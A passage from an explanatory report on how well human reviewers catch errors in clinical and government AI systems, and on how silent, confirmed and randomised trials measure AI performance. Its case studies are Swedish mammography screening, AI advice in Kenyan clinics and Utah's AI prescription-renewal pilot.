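| Share of suspicious recommendations that are wrong | 67% | 11% |

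Rejecting every suspicious recommendation makes sense with the less accurate AI, but with the more accurate one, the reviewer would reject 98 right recommendations to catch 12 wrong ones. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible would instead approve everything the more accurate AI recommends. The catch rate would then fall from 60% to zero, even though the reviewer was just as skilled and attentive.

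The more accurate AI is still safer in this example, because it leads to 20 wrong actions rather than 100. Rejecting everything suspicious would also be worthwhile if a wrong action did more than about eight times as much harm as a wrongly rejected recommendation. A quick second check of the 110 suspicious cases would probably be better than rejecting or accepting them all.

Errors by an accurate AI are hard to catch partly because they tend to occur on cases that people also find hard. Doctors in the CORA study, working alone, were right on 73% of the questions that CORA answered correctly, but only 52% of those it got wrong. A long run of good advice may also lead people to check less carefully.

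### Green's critique of human oversight

Many governments rely on human review to make the use of algorithms acceptable. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly do the required oversight tasks badly.

Some of the policies restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a human rubber stamp may be enough to avoid the restriction. Others let officials overrule the algorithm, which Green says they often do badly. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight by officials who understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Green objects that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice and that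 automation bias persists even after training.

He also sees a contradiction in the reviewer's job. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, but then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

Green also objects that ineffective oversight can make a flawed system seem safe and shift blame onto the people who operate it. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies that supplied the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had chosen to introduce a system that the chief said was wrong 96% of the time. The EDPS adds that operators may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear what will happen to them if it is right.

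Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. He thinks the public should then be able to review and approve the plan. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

Imperfect review may still stop some harm. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at a child maltreatment hotline who used an algorithm's risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. This evidence is especially relevant because it comes from live work.

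Another reply is that better design can make review more effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which an AI proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this makes decisions more accurate than letting people choose from all possible answers. Green accepts that research may improve oversight, but doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem.

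Reviewers usually reject wrong advice more often than right advice, so their checks have some value, but they can introduce more errors than they correct. In the CORA study, doctors reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, and gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. They were wrong 128 times in total, compared with 92 if they had accepted every answer. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

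This supports Green's claim that people often overrule algorithms at the wrong times, at least when the person and the algorithm have the same information and each question has one right answer. But a hotline worker may know something about a family that the score does not reflect. A reviewer who makes more mistakes than the AI can also be useful if wrong actions do far more harm than rejected recommendations.

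The traffic-light trial supports the claim that design matters, although people could still miss many errors after a gain of 7.6 points. None of these experiments tests Green's argument about blame, because the participants were not accountable for harm to real patients. That argument depends on cases such as Detroit and Robodebt. Better catch rates would not fully answer it, because an agency could have excellent reviewers and still blame them for the few errors they missed.

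### From the laboratory to live work

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. Catch rates measured in the laboratory may be higher or lower than those in live clinical work, and it is hard to say which is more likely.

These catch rates may be too high because participants know their decisions are being studied and because they meet wrong advice unusually often. Wrong advice made up half of the recommendations for the doctors in Pakistan who received flawed advice, and 30% of the recommendations for the last 40 mammograms. People who notice several errors in an hour may become more careful than people who see one a month.

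The rates at which participants catch wrong AI recommendations in experiments may be too low because participants usually can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. Chanda and colleagues told their doctors not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other outside resources. A wrong answer in an experiment also harms nobody, so participants may have less reason to check carefully. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* points out that participants who aren't told how well an AI performed in earlier tests may assume that it is validated and free of errors.

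Trust can also change with experience, but only one of the 45 studies followed doctors' decisions with AI over time, and none gave the doctors feedback on their performance.

Live records rarely show how often people catch wrong recommendations, because they do not identify which recommendations were wrong. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors left 143 of 960 AI-written notes (15%) unedited. Some doctors changed an average of 2% of the words, and others changed 69%. These figures do not measure how many errors doctors caught, since an unedited note may have been accurate and a heavily edited one may still contain its most serious error. Even with a reference standard, the result can depend on which standard researchers choose, as the study of knee X-rays showed.

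A hospital or agency can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting wrong recommendations among real ones, provided that someone stops any approved errors before they affect anybody. The planted errors need to resemble the ones the AI actually makes, because reviewers who spot an obvious wrong dose may still miss a plausible wrong diagnosis. The hospital or agency should also record how often reviewers reject correct recommendations.

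## What silent, confirmed and randomised trials can each show

A hospital can test an AI on live cases in three ways. It can hide the output from everyone who makes decisions. It can show staff the output and require them to approve it before anyone acts. Or it can show the output only in randomly chosen cases and compare the results with those in the other cases. Each design tests something different, so a good result in one does not establish a good result in the others.

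| Design | Who sees the AI's output | What it estimates | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Researchers only | The accuracy of the AI alone | How people would respond to the output |
| Live trial with confirmation | The person who decides | The performance of the person and the AI together | How often the AI alone is right, or what would have happened without it |
| Randomised trial | The person who decides, in one group only | The difference the AI makes to decisions or outcomes | How often the AI alone is right |

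In the running example, a silent trial with a sound reference standard would show that the AI finds 160 of the 200 people with the condition and raises 490 false alarms. If a reviewer approves 95% of the correct flags and catches 80% of the false alarms, a trial with confirmation would show 152 correct actions and 98 wrong ones. Neither trial shows what the doctors would have done without the AI. If they would have found 130 of the 200 people, the AI helps another 22. If they would have found 165, fewer people get the treatment they need with the AI. Only a trial with a comparison group could distinguish these two situations.

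### Testing an AI in silence

A silent trial can reveal a failure before it affects anyone. On stored data, the Toronto model that predicted which infants had an obstructed kidney had an AUC of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance of scoring a random infant with an obstruction higher than a random infant without one. On live patients, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Kwong and colleagues found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstruction and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for these shifts, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases. They needed the further sets because a model adjusted to fit the cases it failed on will do better on those cases.

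There is no agreed way to run such a trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025, and found only 75 that met its criteria. They gave the method different names and different purposes. Most measured technical performance, but relatively few discussed how staff would work with the tool or what patients and staff thought of it. (The Toronto team did ask, and learned that patients knew little about how the model would be used in their care.)

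The larger gap is that far fewer studies reported checking the AI's output against a clinical ground truth. Running a trial on live cases may not make its AUC any more reliable if the answers used to calculate it are incomplete or unexplained.

An international group, the Collaboration for Translational AI Trials (CANAIRI), hopes to improve this. It will develop best-practice standards by consensus, according to Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*. The university led the scoping review. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, calls the lack of guidance concerning because AI models that haven't been thoroughly tested can be unpredictable in real settings. Just requiring every silent trial to state where its right answers came from, and for which cases, would make the results much easier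 to compare.

Even a well-run silent trial cannot show a benefit to patients, because nobody acts on the AI's output. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early outcome that is correlated with the one that matters, which gives an indirect indication at best. Running the AI silently also prevents it from influencing the outcomes it predicts, but ordinary care still influences them. If a doctor spots the warning signs of a heart attack unaided and prevents it, the AI's correct warning looks like a false alarm.

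### What confirmation does to the evidence

Once people act on the AI's output, it becomes much harder to judge the AI from the hospital's ordinary records. An approval shows only that a reviewer agreed with the AI, and the record of harm leaves out every mistake that a reviewer stopped.

Suppose an AI makes 3,000 recommendations, a doctor checks each one, and none of the wrong ones gets through. Zero in 3,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,000. But this is the rate for the AI and the doctor together. The rate for the AI alone is:

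AI's error rate = rate of errors that get through ÷ (1 − catch rate)

The AI could be making up to 5 errors per 1,000 if the doctor catches 80% of wrong recommendations, and up to 20 if the doctor catches 95%. A spotless record is weaker evidence about the AI when the doctor catches more errors, and it does not show that the AI would be safe without the doctor. A programme that plans to gradually remove the doctor's approval, as Utah's prescription pilot does, needs other evidence of the AI's own error rate.

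Outcomes are also a misleading reference standard when treatment works. Suppose the condition in the running example is a future event, such as a stroke. Without treatment, 200 of the 10,000 people would have one. The AI flags 160 of them and 490 others, and doctors treat all 650. A researcher later uses who had a stroke as the reference standard.

| Strokes prevented among people treated | Strokes after a warning | Strokes without a warning | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
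|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 40 | 80% | 25% |
| Half | 80 | 40 | 67% | 12% |
| 90% | 16 | 40 | 29% | 2% |

The AI gives the same warnings in every row. In the last row it has helped to prevent 144 strokes, but from the records it appears to miss most strokes and to be wrong almost every time it gives a warning. A hospital that monitored the AI this way might switch it off because warnings that helped to prevent strokes were counted as false alarms.

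The hospital would make the opposite error if it counted every warning that led to treatment as correct. All 650 warnings would then look correct, including the 490 for people who were never going to have a stroke. Once the AI's warning has affected a patient, neither the outcome nor the treatment can show whether the warning was correct.

Using approvals as training labels can carry errors into the next version of the AI. In the running example, the reviewer with an 80% catch rate approves 250 flags, of which 98 are wrong. The labels also count 48 people with the condition as healthy, because the AI never flagged 40 of them and the reviewer rejected the flags for the other eight. A new version that reproduced these labels exactly would appear perfect when scored against approvals, but its true sensitivity would be 76%, lower than that of the version it replaced.

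The new version raises far fewer false alarms, 98 instead of 490. But these are the kind that this reviewer accepts, so the confirmation step may now stop very few of them. The new version still misses the cases that the AI missed before, because nobody reviewed them and no label corrects them. Real labels would be less regular than these. Developers can limit the problem by adding labels from people who have not seen the AI's output.

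In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from clinics in Kenya whose staff used advice from a language model. They judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of these encounters, and 67 of those recommendations (about 58%) appeared in the final notes. Anyone who later treated the notes as correct answers would count those 67 recommendations as successes, and a model trained on the notes could learn to repeat them.

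### Separating the AI's contribution from the person's

Organisers can recover much of what confirmation hides, but they have to plan for it before the trial starts.

The easiest step is to record the person's unaided judgement, the AI's output and the final decision separately. These records show how often the AI changed someone's mind and, with a reference standard, whether the change was for the better. But the unaided judgement must be a considered one, and a busy doctor who knows that the AI's answer will follow may enter a quick guess.

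The reference standard can come from a blinded panel that judges a random sample of cases, including some that the AI did not flag and some that the doctor rejected. This works for questions that a panel can answer from the records, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The panel cannot establish whether treatment prevented a stroke in a particular patient, because it cannot know what would have happened to that patient without treatment.

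That question requires a comparison group. If the organisers hide the AI's output in a random tenth of cases, they have a small silent trial inside the live one. In the stroke example, the AI would give warnings for about 65 people in the hidden tenth, and about 16 of them (25%) would have a stroke. Among the people whose warnings doctors saw, 12% would have a stroke if treatment prevented half the strokes. The 25% estimates how often the AI's warnings are right, and the difference between the two rates estimates how much good the warnings do.

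The hidden tenth would contain only about 20 strokes, 16 of them with a warning, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Some patients whose warnings were hidden might also have been saved if the warnings had been shown. Hiding the output is easier to justify while nobody knows whether it helps than after good evidence shows that it does.

The organisers must also choose what to randomise. Randomly hiding the AI's output in some cases gives the most comparable groups, but doctors may learn from the AI and apply the lesson to cases where they can't see it, which would make the comparison understate the AI's effect. Randomising doctors instead of cases reduces this problem, but the trial then needs many doctors, because one unusually good doctor affects the results for hundreds of patients.

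### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes it as the first completed randomised trial of AI in mammography screening.

In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as is normal in Europe. In the other group, an AI called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image.

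Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the AI could not call a woman back by itself. The AI's marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were instructed to turn them on only at the end of their reading. The radiologists then decided whether to call the woman back, or took a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

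The AI still had considerable influence. The radiologists could see the risk score throughout, so their first look was not fully independent of the AI. They were also told to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI also determined whether a second radiologist saw the images, so a woman with cancer who received a low score lost the second reader who might have found it.

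Before each session, the sixteen radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, so that differences in their skill would not bias the comparison. They knew which group they were reading, but the women did not know which group they were in.

The reference standard for cancer was a laboratory examination of tissue from a biopsy or an operation. The researchers found the cases through patient records and the regional cancer registry.

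| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of women called back who had cancer | 30% | 26% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a smaller difference that was not quite significant.

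These early results could not show how many cancers screening missed in each group, because a woman whose mammogram looks normal doesn't have a biopsy. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years. For example, a woman may find a lump eight months after her screening, and a biopsy then shows cancer. Neither the AI nor the radiologist who read her mammogram has any part in that diagnosis, so interval cancers are unusually good evidence of what the screening missed.

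*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The upper limit of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, narrowly met this test.

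Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has a more optimistic headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases". The group with AI did have fewer, 82 against 93, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). That group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 against 59, but Gommers and colleagues report that comparison only descriptively. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most women without a large rise in missed cancers, which is useful where radiologists are scarce.

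The sensitivity figures look stronger, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Each figure is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers known two years later, which is 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. But random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the 65 additional cancers in the AI group probably have counterparts in the control group that nobody had found after two years.

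If the control group also had about 420 cancers, its sensitivity was closer to 62%, and the AI's advantage was larger than published. But some of the additional cancers may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping the women. It is somewhat reassuring that 53 of the 76 additional cancers found at screening were invasive and that the mildest grade of non-invasive cancer did not increase. Later screening rounds and longer follow-up would give a better idea of how many of the additional cancers were harmless.

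MASAI does not show how accurate Transpara is on its own, because a radiologist read every examination. It also cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. Transpara did not analyse the control group's mammograms during the trial. Running it on those stored images now would amount to a silent trial with two years of follow-up already complete, and would show how many of the 93 interval cancers it would have flagged.

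*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as a separate third reader. Radiologists discussed any case that the AI scored above a threshold, even if neither of the first two readers had selected it. This design lets researchers work out from one group of women what several reading arrangements would have found. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and so did the AI alone (0.98, 0.93 to 1.04). The result for the AI alone still involved some human judgement, because radiologists discussed the cases that the AI selected.

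The same review pooled these two trials with a Korean study in which each radiologist worked alone with AI support. It advised readers not to use the pooled figure because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers treat most patients at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. They have three years of training and a one-year internship, and they often work without a doctor to consult. In early 2024, Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool that commented on a patient's notes when they asked it to. The harmful advice that reached 67 patients' notes came from this period.

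*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports an internal audit of 100 randomly selected cases from the early months, in which Penda's quality team rated none of the AI's responses as unsafe. The outside physicians, by contrast, found harmful advice in 7.8% of the records they reviewed. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be less than 1 in 1,000. The tool or its users may have changed in the meantime, but the two groups may also have judged harm differently.

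Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025. The new version, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the notes as the clinical officer fills them in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a message that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer doesn't have to change anything. The person decides first and the AI checks, which reverses the usual confirmation step.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinical officers in each clinic access to the AI tool. For the other half, the tool ran silently and recorded the signals it would have shown. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who judged the visits.

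Those 108 physicians used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know that the study involved an AI or which group each visit belonged to. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

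About a quarter of the visits had two physician raters, who agreed on whether there was a diagnostic error only about two-thirds of the time (kappa 0.23). Since the physicians didn't know who had used the AI, random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious concern is that they judged the notes, not the patients. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, and a fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported.

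The raters also judged visits where the AI had no objection, so the study gives some idea of what it missed.

| Share of visits with an error, according to physicians | Last signal red | Last signal yellow | Last signal green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

The colours gave useful information about diagnosis and treatment but not about the choice of tests, and a green signal was far from a guarantee. The table combines both groups of officers, including those who had already changed their notes in response to a signal, so figures from the silent group alone would be a cleaner measure of the AI.

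Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits. Their ratings showed 22% and 19% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues raise one possible explanation: officers had been revising their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, and related models then graded the result. Penda had encouraged these revisions by showing officers how often they left a red signal unresolved compared with their colleagues. The models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other, so they may be useful for checking large numbers of visits, but they are too closely related to the tool to measure its benefit.

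A silent trial may also harm patients by hiding urgent warnings from clinicians. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw an officer without access to the tool and later died. The AI had recorded several red signals recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but nobody saw them. In the other group, an infant died after the AI had recommended oxygen, at a time when the signals did not always appear on the screen. Reviewers thought that following the advice might have prevented both deaths. Organisers of a silent trial should therefore decide in advance whether anyone will watch for urgent warnings and when that person may reveal them to the clinician.

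About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said that they were not feeling better. Chance could explain this difference, and only about 38% of patients answered. Whether patients looked for help elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

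*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. It began four days after the first study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

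The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants who did not know each patient's group telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians from a panel of six then judged each reported event separately, without seeing the AI's output or the officer's group. If they could not agree after discussion, a third decided. This process is a much more independent standard than a rating of the officer's notes.

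Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is not statistically significant. The adjustment changes the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it, while at another, 24 saw an officer without it and 329 saw one with it. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but anything from 13 fewer to one more is plausible.

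The trial therefore did not establish whether the tool helps patients within two weeks. The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, a halving of the failure rate. Some officers in the comparison group may also have used the tool in the earlier study and remembered what they learned, which would make the two groups in the later trial more alike. During the earlier study, the share of visits that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the signals and hardly changed among the others.

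The same panel found that officers with the tool wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. It also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red signals and rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases, which suggests that ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. But the panel had to see the advice to rate it, which may have made the advice more persuasive, and a review of red signals cannot reveal problems the AI missed.

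Some benefits may take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri, with the tool's help, noticed a sign of a heart defect in an infant. A specialist confirmed it and started treatment. Njeri said that on any other day "that child would have just gone home". If so, the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded no failure. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending the trial to look for differences in deaths and hospital admissions, but decided against it after calculations suggested that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect.

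## Reducing confirmation in stages: the Utah prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions. At first, a physician has to approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but the plan is to remove this confirmation step in stages if the results are good enough.

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to authorise a prescription renewal. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree with a licensing authority to relax a rule for one company for a limited time, so that the state can learn how a new product performs. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* relaxes the renewal rule for Doctronic for 12 months. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft.

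### How the AI handles a request

A patient proves their identity online and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks a national record of filled prescriptions. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalate the request to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, from vitamins to blood thinners.

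The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes among the information that a full health record may contain but the pharmacy record does not. For example, a hospital may have told a patient last month to stop taking a drug, but the prescription still looks active. The AI will have this information only if the patient mentions it.

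The AI can mistakenly recommend a renewal that needed a physician's attention, or escalate one that didn't. The first mistake is usually more dangerous, but a patient who runs out of medicine while waiting for a physician can also be harmed.

### The three phases

Published descriptions of the phases conflict. Part 3C of the agreement's Schedule B sets out the phases as the parties originally agreed them, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes one later change.

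| Phase | What physicians review | Signed agreement | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group |
| Two | Every renewal decision, after the AI has issued it | Next 1,000 patients | None listed |
| Three | A monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | None listed |

Phase one originally covered 250 patients in total and now covers 250 prescriptions per group. The FAQ doesn't date the change, but Fortune (2026) already described a rule of 250 per medication category in January. The 10% sample comes in phase three. Under the agreement, physicians must first review every decision for another 1,000 patients, although Fortune and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both place the sample straight after phase one.

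The new rule makes phase one much longer. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular medicines, mental health medicines and blood thinners. If these classes are the groups, the AI must handle at least 2,250 prescriptions before all of them can advance.

The rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. The 250 prescriptions in a group may therefore come from far fewer than 250 patients. Because one patient's renewals are not independent of each other, the group would then provide less information than 250 renewals for different patients.

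Even after a group reaches 250, the office must approve its move to the next phase. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (July 2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every refill and that Doctronic expected to fully automate refills soon. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026. The office can extend the agreement, but the FAQ reports neither an extension nor a move to phase two, so phase one is the latest confirmed stage.

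The office has also started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, mentions the evaluation but gives no results.

### The first five months

The evidence Doctronic offered before the launch came from a different task. Its proposal cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time. Urgent care deals largely with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits the patient. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the only publication about the technology by July was a paper by company scientists that no independent experts had reviewed. Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year.

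In May 2026, the office published figures from the first five months of the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed these disputed cases. Counting a recommendation as appropriate if either physician approved it raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%.

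The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed that 69% of these needed more information and called the other 31% overly cautious.

Reports of the data give these percentages but not the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The next table shows what the percentages would mean for 1,000 requests, using the first physician's judgement.

| | Physician wants more information | Physician does not | Total |
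|---|---|---|---|
| AI escalates | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| AI recommends renewal | 65 | 655 | 720 |
| Total | 258 | 742 | 1,000 |

The 91% describes only the second row. For safety, the AI's main task is to identify requests that need a physician's attention. Physicians wanted more information about 258 of the 1,000 requests. The AI escalated 193 of those and would have renewed the other 65. With the physicians' judgment as the reference standard, its sensitivity in escalating these requests was 75%.

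Overall, the AI and the first physician agreed on about 85% of requests. A program that recommended renewal every time would have agreed with the physicians on 74%.

All these figures could be far off if the sample was small. With 250 requests, for example, the 91% would be compatible with true rates from 86% to 94%, and the 75% with true rates from 63% to 84%.

The office considers overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and writes that it isn't rushing to reduce it. That seems sensible, since an unnecessary escalation usually harms a patient less than a dangerous renewal. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This could remove many of the 87 unnecessary escalations, but it could also turn some of the 193 justified ones into renewals. Any such change would require new measurements, because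 the old figures come from a more cautious system.

### From 91% to 97%

The second physician saw only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. This is a form of discrepant analysis.

Of the 720 recommendations in the table, the first physician approved 655 and the second approved about 43 of the other 65, for a total of about 698, or 97%. If the second physician had decided by coin flip, the figure would still have risen to about 95.5%.

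Suppose a second physician had also reviewed the 655 approved cases and wanted more information about 5% of them. Both physicians would then have approved about 622 of the 720 cases, or 86%. The AI could score 97% if one approval is enough and 86% if it needs two. The actual two-approval score is unknown because the 655 cases had no second review, but it can't be higher than 91% (655 of 720).

The second review also raises the AI's sensitivity from 75% to 90% if the 43 recommendations that the second physician approved no longer count as mistakes. The AI then failed to escalate only 22 requests that needed attention. The second physicians may well have been right about many of these cases, since doctors differ in how readily they ask for another test. But a fair procedure would give a second review to a random sample of all cases, including escalations and approvals.

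Such a sample would also be needed to test the claim in the state's slides that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The second physicians disagreed with the first in about two-thirds of the cases they saw, but they saw only disputed cases, so this rate does not show how often two physicians normally agree. Even if the claim is correct, it may not be very reassuring, because physicians' agreement with each other is a low standard for the AI to match if they often disagree.

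Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) cites the 97% and concludes that the first review of the pilot "looks very reasonable". The results are encouraging in that physicians did not find large numbers of plainly unsuitable renewals. But the first physician's 91% better summarizes how often reviewers accepted the AI's recommendations.

### What the physicians knew

The physicians who reviewed the recommendations worked for Doctronic, which had an interest in the result. This doesn't mean they were careless or biased.

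The reviewing physicians also appear to have known the AI's answer. The published descriptions have the AI recommend a renewal before a physician reviews it, and none mentions hiding the recommendation. In any case, a physician who receives a request as a proposed renewal can tell what the AI decided. Automation bias may therefore have raised the agreement rate. The reviewers questioned 9% of the recommendations, but it is unclear how many more they would have questioned without seeing the AI's answer.

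A blinded physician could still miss the same problems as the AI, because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the AI and the physician could both approve a drug that the hospital had stopped.

Agreement also does not show what happened to the patients. A study of outcomes would need to follow them for at least the 30 to 90 days that a renewal lasts, looking for side effects, hospital visits, missed tests and interruptions in treatment, and compare them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

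After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had little evidence of this kind. Its status report on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where its physicians disagreed with the AI, and none of the reported cases was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate". Those ratings leave out cases in which the AI and the physician agreed but were both wrong. Physicians were also approving every prescription at the time, so the absence of reported incidents reveals little about the AI alone.

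### The rule of three

Even if 250 renewals passed an ideal check without a serious error, that would prove little, as a short calculation shows.

If the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of renewals, and each renewal is independent of the others, the chance of finding no errors in *n* renewals is:

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

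(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

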